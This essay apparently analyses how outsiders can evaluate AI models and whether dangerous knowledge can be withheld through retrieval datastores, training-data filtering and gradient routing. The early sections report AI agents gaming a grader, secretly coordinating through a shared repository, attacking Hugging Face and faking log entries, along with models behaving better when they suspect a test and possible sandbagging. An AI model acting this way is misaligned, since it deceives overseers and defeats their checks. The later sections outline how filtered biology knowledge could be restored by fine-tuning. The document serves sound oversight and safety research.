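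Other models err in the opposite direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of an agent behaviour benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it suggests that an evaluator could not safely assume Fable 5.2 would behave as well outside a test.

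Models might also hide an ability. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either by its own choice or on human instruction, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The second possibility is a problem for enclaves because a company could train a model to act ignorant whenever it recognised a test, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. The enclave would hold the same weights that serve customers, so the hashes would match and would not reveal the deception.

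Evaluators can look for such behaviour in the model's written reasoning, but this may not work for much longer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

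Evaluators can also learn about a model from its activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used them to audit Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The evidence passed Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

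An outside evaluator could use an enclave to try to find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The evaluator could find the activation pattern associated with that suspicion, use steering to weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changed. The company would keep its weights, and only the rates of misbehaviour with and without steering would have to leave the enclave. This would be a much better use of the technology than running another secret question set on a model whose internals the evaluator can't see, though it would depend on the steering affecting only the suspicion.

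More realistic tests would help too. OpenAI already takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has new models continue them. An enclave could let an outside evaluator run such a test on conversations the evaluator is not allowed to read. The evaluator would still have to trust the company's selection of conversations, and tests of agents would still need simulated tools, which might reveal to the agents that they are being tested.

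### What METR learned from records

Testing a model before release is one part of overseeing it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists two others, monitoring models in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigation in August 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn without running a new test.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and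 encrypted it.

They found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating through a shared software repository. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that graded them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the grading worked.

An enclave test of one model would almost certainly have missed this attack, which grew out of hundreds of agents sharing discoveries over several days. The main model was also an internal one that customers could not use. The investigators had to keep revising their questions. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. In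 an enclave, where both parties approve the code in advance, each such revision could require another round of negotiation.

METR had to trust OpenAI in ways that an enclave is meant to avoid. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, supplied the records and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals disclosed in the report. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had earlier called for investigations into such causes, which could take weeks or months, according to another report in The Decoder. OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

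In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked some entries, so the log showed one command while the computer ran another. Hardware that signed each log as the agents worked could prove that nobody had edited it later, but it would have signed the fake entries too. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to have AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

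A signature also wouldn't show that OpenAI had handed over every transcript. METR checked this by comparing the agents' messages with the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company could let outsiders run the same comparison in an enclave on records it didn't want to show them, but someone would first have to know that both sets of records existed.

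## How does a retrieval model keep knowledge outside its weights?

Whereas an enclave hides a whole model, OpenMined's second proposal would move much of the model's factual knowledge into a datastore that the developer could withhold. This works only if that knowledge isn't also stored elsewhere, and the most common way of adding lookup to a language model doesn't meet that condition.

### Adding lookup to a finished model

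The common method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A company might use RAG so that a chatbot can answer questions about its staff handbook. But the chatbot's model finished training before anyone added the search program, so its weights still contain everything it learned, and it answers from them alone when it doesn't have the handbook.

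OpenMined had in mind models like DeepMind's RETRO, which learn to use retrieved text during training. A footnote to its proposal distinguishes these models from RAG, though *Open Horizons*, a later OpenMined post, calls the approach RAG. A model that can consult a datastore throughout its training has less need to memorise facts, but RETRO does not seem to memorise fewer of them.

### How RETRO works

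*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., December 2021) introduced RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer. RETRO's datastore holds text in chunks of 64 tokens, each stored with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. BERT, an older language model, converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for chunks with similar content.

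RETRO also writes in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, BERT computes the chunk's embedding, and a search program finds its nearest neighbours, the stored chunks with the closest embeddings. A small additional network processes these neighbours and the text that followed them. RETRO then uses attention, the calculation that determines how much each piece of text affects the next word, to draw on them while it writes the next 64 tokens. Searching two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds.

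The text that follows a neighbour is more useful than the neighbour itself. In a small version of the model, the neighbours alone gave 22% of the improvement from retrieval, while the text after them gave 56% on its own. In an example from Borgeaud and colleagues, RETRO continued a prompt about beavers by writing about their teeth, tails and lodges when it had the datastore, but soon moved on to frogs and golden retrievers without it.

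### What the comparison with GPT-3 measured

OpenMined's case for RETRO relies on the model matching GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the weights. Borgeaud and colleagues compared the two only on how well they predicted text from the Pile, a public collection that ranges from court rulings to computer code. They measured this in bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns the actual text a higher probability. RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, scored better than GPT-3 on 13 of 16 parts of the Pile. The comparison did not cover answering questions, reasoning or following instructions.

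Lookup doesn't explain all of RETRO's lead. Borgeaud and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and no datastore, and it beat GPT-3 on nine of the 16 parts. The size comparison also leaves out the datastore, which held 1.75 trillion tokens and needed 93 terabytes. A small datastore would have helped far less. On general web pages, RETRO scored 0.66 bits per byte with the full datastore. With a datastore of 4 billion tokens, about the size of Wikipedia, it scored 0.78, the same as the ordinary model.

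The most important result for withholding knowledge is that RETRO scored 0.78 with its datastore turned off, the same as the ordinary model. This suggests that the weights kept about as much information as usual and the datastore added more, although OpenMined wrote that information had moved from the weights to the datastore. RETRO's training text and datastore came from the same collection, and nothing in the training discouraged memorising it.

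Borgeaud and colleagues also turned already trained models into retrieval models by adding new parts and training only those. The new parts made up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. The original weights did not change, so the knowledge stored in them remained.

### Mixing two predictions

An earlier method, kNN-LM, makes it easier to see what deleting a datastore does. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a datastore with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry records the token and an embedding of the words before it. To predict the next word, the system finds the entries whose preceding words most resemble the current text and checks which word followed each. An entry at distance d counts in proportion to e<sup>−d</sup>, so closer entries matter more. Adding up the entries for each word gives the datastore's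 prediction, p<sub>store</sub>. The model makes its own prediction, p<sub>model</sub>, and the final probability is a weighted average:

p = λ·p<sub>store</sub> + (1 − λ)·p<sub>model</sub>

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the datastore counts.

Suppose the text so far is "Napoleon was born in" and the search finds two entries. The entry at distance 1 has "Ajaccio" as its next word, and the entry at distance 2.39 has "Paris". They count for about 0.368 and 0.092, so p<sub>store</sub> for "Ajaccio" is 0.8 (0.368 ÷ 0.460). If the model alone gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.1 and λ is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.31 (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1).

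Deleting entries from the datastore doesn't change the model's weights. If the developer deletes the whole datastore, only the model's prediction remains, so the probability returns to 0.1. If the developer deletes only the entry for "Ajaccio", the probability falls to 0.07 (0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.1).

Khandelwal and colleagues added a datastore of about 3 billion tokens to a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with no further training. The model's perplexity fell from 19.6 to 13.7, lower than the 15.2 of a similar model trained on all 3 billion tokens. A perplexity of 10 means a model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

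The best value of λ was 0.25 when the datastore held the same text the model had trained on. It rose to 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted books using a datastore of books. Relying on the datastore helped more when the model had learned less about the type of text being predicted. The main drawback is storage. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes for 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, compared with 215 gigabytes for RETRO.

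### Training on one collection and looking up another

If a model memorises whatever it trains on, a developer can keep some text out of training and put it in the datastore instead. Min, Gururangan and colleagues did this in *SILO Language Models* (2023) to reduce the legal risks of using copyrighted text. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on text that was out of copyright or freely licensed, and put riskier text, such as news and emails, in a datastore. The training text for the version they tested most was largely computer code and legal documents.

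They compared it with Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on a much broader collection. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | SILO, no datastore | SILO with kNN-LM datastore | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 5.7 | Not reported | 5.6 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 12.5 | Not reported | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
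| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Summaries of medical research grants | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Mostly copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight types outside SILO's training | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

SILO roughly matched Pythia on the types of text it had trained on, and did much worse on the others. The datastore closed 91% of the average gap, but its effect varied widely by type of text. With the datastore, SILO beat Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but closed only 28% of the gap on copyrighted books. Min and colleagues also tried pasting retrieved passages into the prompt, as in RAG, but this reduced the average only to 16.9.

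The set-up favoured SILO in two ways. In each test, SILO's datastore held the same type of text as the test, which a developer could not always arrange. Pythia had no datastore in this comparison, and it improved when Min and colleagues gave it one.

SILO comes closer than RETRO to what OpenMined wanted, because its weights were never trained on the text in its datastore. But dividing knowledge by document is crude. A court ruling about a faulty drug may describe the same side effects as a clinical note, so a model could learn them from the ruling even if every clinical note were kept only in the datastore.

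### Hiding facts during training

Limited memory language models divide knowledge between their weights and an external database, fact by fact. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) introduced them as "large memory" models. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark specific facts in 1,000 documents and used the results to train a smaller model to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", the marked fact is "Ajaccio", and the database records it as Napoleon's birthplace. The whole collection produced 54.6 million database entries. They then inserted a lookup request before each marked fact in the training text.

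When they trained the model to predict this text, Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens that a lookup would supply. As a formula, the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

L = −Σ<sub>t∉M</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub><t</sub>)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t, x<sub><t</sub> is all the text before it, and M is the set of positions that looked-up facts occupy. The loss rises if the model fails to predict "was born in" or fails to request the birthplace. It does not rise if the model fails to predict "Ajaccio", so training puts no direct pressure on the weights to store it.

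Zhao and colleagues tested this with FactScore, which measures the share of claims in model-written short biographies that a trusted source supports. Their largest model, with 382 million weights, scored 31.9%. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 34.0%. RAG still did better at some tasks, such as completing factual statements, where a RAG model with 355 million weights was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for a limited memory model of the same size.

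Many facts don't fit into a database of people, places and relations. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from July 2026, can store any short piece of text. It also changes how the model requests an entry. The model produces a marker, and the system uses the model's activations at that point as the search query, then inserts the closest entry into the text. During training, the model learns to produce similar activations for an unfinished sentence and a question with the same answer, so "Napoleon was born in" should match "Where was Napoleon born?" and not an unrelated question.

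The largest version has 360 million weights and was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. For the tests below, it used a datastore of about 240 million facts from Wikipedia. Feldman and colleagues also ran tests in which they disabled lookup by preventing the model from producing the marker.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with lookup | Co-LMLM, lookup disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
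| Less famous subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Difficult factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Accuracy of biographies (FactScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

With lookup disabled, Co-LMLM scored below the ordinary model on four of the five tests. Co-LMLM's result is much better evidence that training can keep facts out of the weights than RETRO's, which only fell to the level of an ordinary model. But training did not keep out all of them, since Co-LMLM still completed a third of the statements correctly without lookup, and its biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's.

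The datastore also makes facts easier to remove. In a standard test of forgetting, Feldman and colleagues deleted the entries containing the material to be forgotten. On that material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned it, and the model's other abilities did not get worse.

### The gap to the leading models

Feldman and colleagues report that Co-LMLM scores about the same as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA Verified and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison favors Co-LMLM because the benchmark is meant to measure what a model remembers, and Co-LMLM could look facts up while the commercial models had to answer from memory. Neither commercial model is among the strongest now available, and a test of short facts is a poor measure of how well a model can write software or plan an experiment.

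GLM-5.1, the open-weight model that Pour Demain examined, has roughly 2,000 times as many weights as Co-LMLM and 100 times as many as RETRO. Feldman and colleagues call their experiments modest in scale and leave larger ones to future work.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, investigated how the value of lookup changes as models grow. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, then pasted five retrieved passages into each prompt. These were therefore RAG models, not models trained to depend on lookup. The results fitted the formula

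L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C·(N/10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−δ</sup>·(D/10N)<sup>−ζ</sup>·log(1 + ηR/10<sup>9</sup>)

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. P is the loss without lookup, and C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted separately for each test. For SimpleQA, δ was about 0.81. A model ten times as large, with training data in proportion, would therefore get only about 15% as much benefit (10<sup>−0.81</sup> ≈ 0.15).

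That figure refers to the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On multiple-choice tests, larger models with more training generally gained more in accuracy, so the study doesn't support a simple prediction for a model hundreds of times larger.

Singh and colleagues also found that a datastore with one token per weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed. In RETRO, by contrast, a datastore of 9 billion tokens, slightly more than one per weight, improved the score only from 0.78 to 0.77, while the full datastore improved it to 0.66. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Singh and colleagues used exam-style questions and stopped at 20 datastore tokens per weight, whereas Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on predicting the text of general web pages and went past 200. A modest datastore may be enough for answering common questions but not for predicting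 the full range of what people write.

The larger models kept 72 to 92% of the benefit from retrieval when the datastore contained only text they had already trained on. A developer therefore can't conclude that knowledge is missing from the weights just because a datastore improves the answers.

### What a lookup tells an outsider

OpenMined expected retrieval to make models more transparent, because RETRO "reveals what sources it uses to respond to queries". A record of the lookups shows which passages the system fetched, but not whether they affected the answer. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) point out that a RAG model may ignore a retrieved passage, blend it with memorised knowledge, or make claims that the passage doesn't support.

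With kNN-LM, anyone who has the numbers can calculate the datastore's influence exactly. In the Napoleon example, the datastore contributed 0.24 of the final probability of 0.31, or 77%, all of it from one entry. The calculation doesn't explain the other 23%, which came from the weights.

RETRO's predictions are harder to trace because retrieved text passes through many layers and mixes with everything else the model has read. Borgeaud and colleagues compared its predictions with and without the datastore, word by word. In an article about the novel *Great Circle*, retrieval made RETRO much better at predicting the name of a magazine, *Publishers Weekly*. But the retrieved passages were about other books that the magazine had reviewed. They gave no evidence that it had reviewed this one, so an outsider who saw them listed as sources could easily be misled.

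Much of RETRO's improvement may come from copying retrieved text. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt a small version of the model and grouped the tokens it had to predict by how many in a row matched a retrieved passage. When five matched, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no match. Almost all the benefit came from matching tokens, and for the rest the datastore made predictions slightly worse on balance.

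Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO does more than copy, because lookup still helped with chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the datastore. Norlund and colleagues reply that even a short match can make a big difference. Their version used about 2.5% as much data as the original, so the original may have copied less. Copied words are at least easy to trace to a source, but the retrieved passages explain much less when a model draws a conclusion that appears in none of them.

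In KARLA, Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to request facts from an existing knowledge base and insert the results between markers that show which words came from lookup. When they gave the models entries that contradicted what the weights contained, the models used the entries. This is much better evidence that the answers came from the knowledge base than a list of sources would be.

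Even so, lookup supplied only 22% of the tokens in test passages on general subjects and 13% in biomedical passages. The weights produced the rest, including the words that connect one fact to another. When a lookup finds nothing, the model uses its weights instead. When it finds several correct answers, such as the many awards Elvis Presley won, the system picks one at random, so a marked fact can be accurate without being the most relevant.

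Outsiders can make these checks only if they have both the model and the datastore. If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders have to trust that the passages it lists are the ones the model received. If the company publishes the model but withholds the biology passages, they can't see what those passages contain or test how they affect an answer. Withholding part of a datastore therefore prevents outsiders from making these checks in the subjects where people may want them most.

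## Does withholding the datastore withhold the capability?

OpenMined proposed publishing a retrieval model without the biology in its datastore, so that nobody could use it to make a biological weapon. The best argument for this plan is that it could work even against people who have the weights, because fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests but cannot recover knowledge that the weights never held. Most users, such as programmers and translators, would hardly notice that the biology was missing.

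The plan assumes that the weights hold little of the withheld knowledge, that outsiders cannot supply a substitute datastore, and that the danger lies mainly in facts, which a datastore can hold, rather than in skills, which are stored in the weights.

### What the published weights would still hold

RETRO, OpenMined's own example, does not meet the first assumption, because it predicted text about as well as an ordinary model even with its datastore turned off. Lookup also helped much more with some kinds of text than with others, reducing the loss by 42% on computer code but only 3% on Wikipedia in the smaller version that Norlund and colleagues built. If a company published such a model without its biology passages, the weights would still contain roughly the biology that an ordinary model learns.

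Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one document, could keep private information out of the weights. It might keep out somebody's home address, but not a fact about viruses that appears in thousands of papers.

Limited memory models, which look up marked facts instead of learning to predict them, come much closer to what the plan needs. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts from the database of the first such model and then asked about them. In 12,228 tests with lookup disabled, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With lookup enabled, it still answered correctly in 0.7% of tests on the model's own database, and in 13.6% on a database designed to make deletion difficult. Nearly all of these answers came from similar entries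 that remained. For example, the model could still name the capital of the United States after that entry was deleted if another entry gave Washington as the seat of the US government. A company that wanted to withhold biology would have to look for such entries under medicine, farming and history too.

The 0.11% is encouraging, but even with the full database, the model gave exactly the right answer in only about 33 to 46% of tests. Raeesi and Roed also left the weights unchanged, whereas someone who downloaded the model could fine-tune it.

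*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives a reason to worry about fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal trained models with 7 billion weights on web text but did not train them to predict a capital city's name after its country's name, much as limited memory models treat facts. When they restored this training at the end, the models reached modest accuracy with 1.1 to 1.8% of the tokens that a new model needed. In one of the models, learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, apparently because the model had already learned a good deal about which capital belonged to which country from the rest of the text.

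### Leaving the subject out of training

A company that wants weights that lack knowledge of biology therefore has to keep biology out of the training text as well as the datastore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works in ordinary language models. The study trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full collection. For another, a filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. For a third, a small language model restored some harmless documents that the filter had removed from the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

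O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that are fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on subjects other than biology did not drop noticeably.

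O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over about 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best of these. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

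### What it costs to undo the filter

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is far more than earlier safeguards withstood but very little compared with training a model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the fine-tuning as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how well the models resisted it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one of these runs would cost about $50 in computing; that price would not stop many people.

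Suitable text may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's questions and documents cost its creators more than $200,000, and expect a collection of truly dangerous material to require rarer expertise. The $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has the text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. The models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins and about as well on the rest, and the effect was larger in bigger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

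Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they resumed training on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy. They point out that the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used only 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. Their Rust model received up to 13%, so a longer attack on the filtered biology models might have done better.

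It is unclear whether stronger models will make filters easier or harder to undo. Marosi and Antal found that a model needs less data to regain a missing ability as its general performance improves. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, however, larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training.

A developer can make recovery more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting that text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their model with 1 billion weights needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone. This is a big improvement, but 20 times $50 is only $1,000. The extra text could be a bigger obstacle than the money if the attacker has trouble finding it.

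### Supplying a substitute

According to OpenMined, one advantage of a retrieval model is that its developer can replace the whole datastore without retraining, in minutes or hours on one ordinary processor. Anyone who downloads the model can do the same. Even if the developer kept its biology passages private, an outsider could fill a new datastore with biology textbooks and journal articles.

It is easy to give a retrieval model a new datastore. Min and colleagues showed with SILO that the datastore can contain passages the model was not trained on. RETRO used a datastore of 600 billion tokens during training and one almost three times as large in testing. Adding new text to Co-LMLM, the newest limited memory model, takes only one program to mark the facts and one pass through the model to create the search keys. Feldman and colleagues increased its datastore this way from about 240 million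 entries to 2.2 billion.

A retrieval model could therefore be riskier to publish than an ordinary model with the same gaps in its training, because it has learned to use whatever datastore it is given well. But an attacker can exploit a filtered model without building a datastore. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, even though their training had left out such material. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

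An agent that can search the web could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool. That is a good answer for a single fact on a well-known website, but it is less convincing when the information is scattered across hundreds of technical papers, since an agent can read them much faster than a person and explain them to someone without the training to follow them.

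Withholding a datastore works best when its contents are hard to find elsewhere, such as a laboratory's unpublished results, but most biological information is easier to find.

### Facts and skills

OpenMined suggested that a model might also keep its cybersecurity knowledge in a separate section, because that knowledge could help somebody write malware. A list of known software flaws would fit easily into a datastore. But finding a new flaw requires working out what a program does and how it could go wrong, and a programmer needs the same ability to fix the flaw. If the user pastes the program into the prompt, the model may not need to look anything up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

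O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as using toxic language or trying to help with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes found that their models became easier to manipulate.

A chess experiment shows how a model can learn most of a skill without seeing examples of it. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested them on positions in which a king was in check. The legal reply that the models ranked highest matched the human player's move 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games. The models were much worse at recognising which replies were legal. When a knight gave check, one small model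 assigned only 57% of its probability to legal moves. Training on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks raised this to 90%, so it took little data to teach that model part of the missing rule.

Dangerous work in biology requires both facts and skills. The skills include interpreting results, planning experiments and working out why one failed, and they are useful throughout science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal relationships. A filter broad enough to catch everything dangerous will probably also remove material that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

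Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a filter has to find nearly all the documents that contribute to an ability, and that a model may still work out harmful information from harmless text. Singh and colleagues found that better lookup helped with tasks that depend on knowledge but made little difference to some others. They think the difficulty in reasoning tasks lies in working with the facts, which still depends mostly on the weights. The more a dangerous task depends on reasoning, the less a developer gains by withholding the datastore.

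### Serving the datastore instead of deleting it

Supporters of the plan can reply that the company could publish the weights with a general datastore and, instead of deleting the biology passages, keep them on a server that only approved researchers can search. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that developers of closed models could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A model's ability to use information it never learned is a weakness if anyone can supply that information, but it makes this arrangement possible.

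The company would keep the usual controls of a hosted service and could correct mistakes in the passages for everyone at once. But it would control only its own collection, so someone refused access could still connect the published weights to a different one.

Supporters can also argue that a partial barrier is worth having. Many people who might misuse a model do not know how to fine-tune one or which papers to collect, and filtering is cheap. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards, since each fails in different ways. This is a good reason to filter a model that the company would publish anyway, but a poor reason to publish one it would otherwise consider too dangerous, because it cannot repair the barrier after release.

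### Copying a served datastore through its answers

Users of a served datastore can also keep what they receive. Borgeaud and colleagues warn that retrieval models can worsen privacy problems because they can copy stored text directly into answers. Co-LMLM does this with every lookup. A user could save the copied text and gradually build a substitute datastore.

The company could block long quotations, but this would make such a service less useful, because lookup seems to help RETRO largely by letting it copy. A paraphrase can also reveal a dangerous fact just as well as a quotation can.

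Limiting the number of searches protects a large collection better than it protects a few important entries. At 1,000 new entries a day, a user would need about 657 years to copy all 240 million entries in Co-LMLM's smaller datastore. Someone who wanted 500 particular entries and knew what to ask could get them in half a day. These figures assume that every search returns something new. The experiments with RETRO and Co-LMLM measured ordinary use, so they do not show how much a determined attacker could extract from a server that monitors for attacks.

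The company might give everyone access to most of its biology entries and remove only the most dangerous ones. Raeesi and Roed's results suggest that the model could still reveal some of the removed information. Even in their simplest databases, which stored each fact only once, the model answered correctly in 3.7% of tests after they had deleted the fact, because the search returned a similar entry. A server would therefore need to check each user's question and what the answer reveals, as well as which entries it holds.

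## Can capabilities be separated inside the weights instead?

A developer can withhold a datastore because it is a separate file, but the skills that make its facts useful stay in the model. Several newer methods try to concentrate a chosen ability, including its skills, in a part of the weights that the developer can remove or lock. Most of them build on gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training text updates.

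### Choosing where a model learns

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. After the model tries to predict a passage, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments according to the subject of the passage. In the simplest version, a weight w changes by

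Δw = −η · m · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, η sets the size of the step, and m is 1 if the passage may change that weight and 0 if it may not. If virology text can change only a small group of weights, deleting that group after training should remove most of the virology.

Filtering the virology out of the training text would be simpler, but gradient routing can tolerate some missing labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single word, "California", to one position in the model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption, and their explanation is that once a group of weights becomes useful for a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject, so the other weights have less to learn.

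However, deleting weights can damage the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. When they deleted the chosen part, the loss rose by 1.69 on biology papers and 1.94 on general web text. They repaired the model with brief fine-tuning, then tried to restore the virology by training on two biology documents. The final loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text, so some of the removal lasted.

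Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage by switching off the set-aside weights whenever the model trained on text it was supposed to keep, so that the other weights learned to work without them. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered text and only 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. However, the model learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

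### GRAM: several models from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, published in July 2026, is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model normally contains a large block of weights that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this block as the core module and adds a small auxiliary module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

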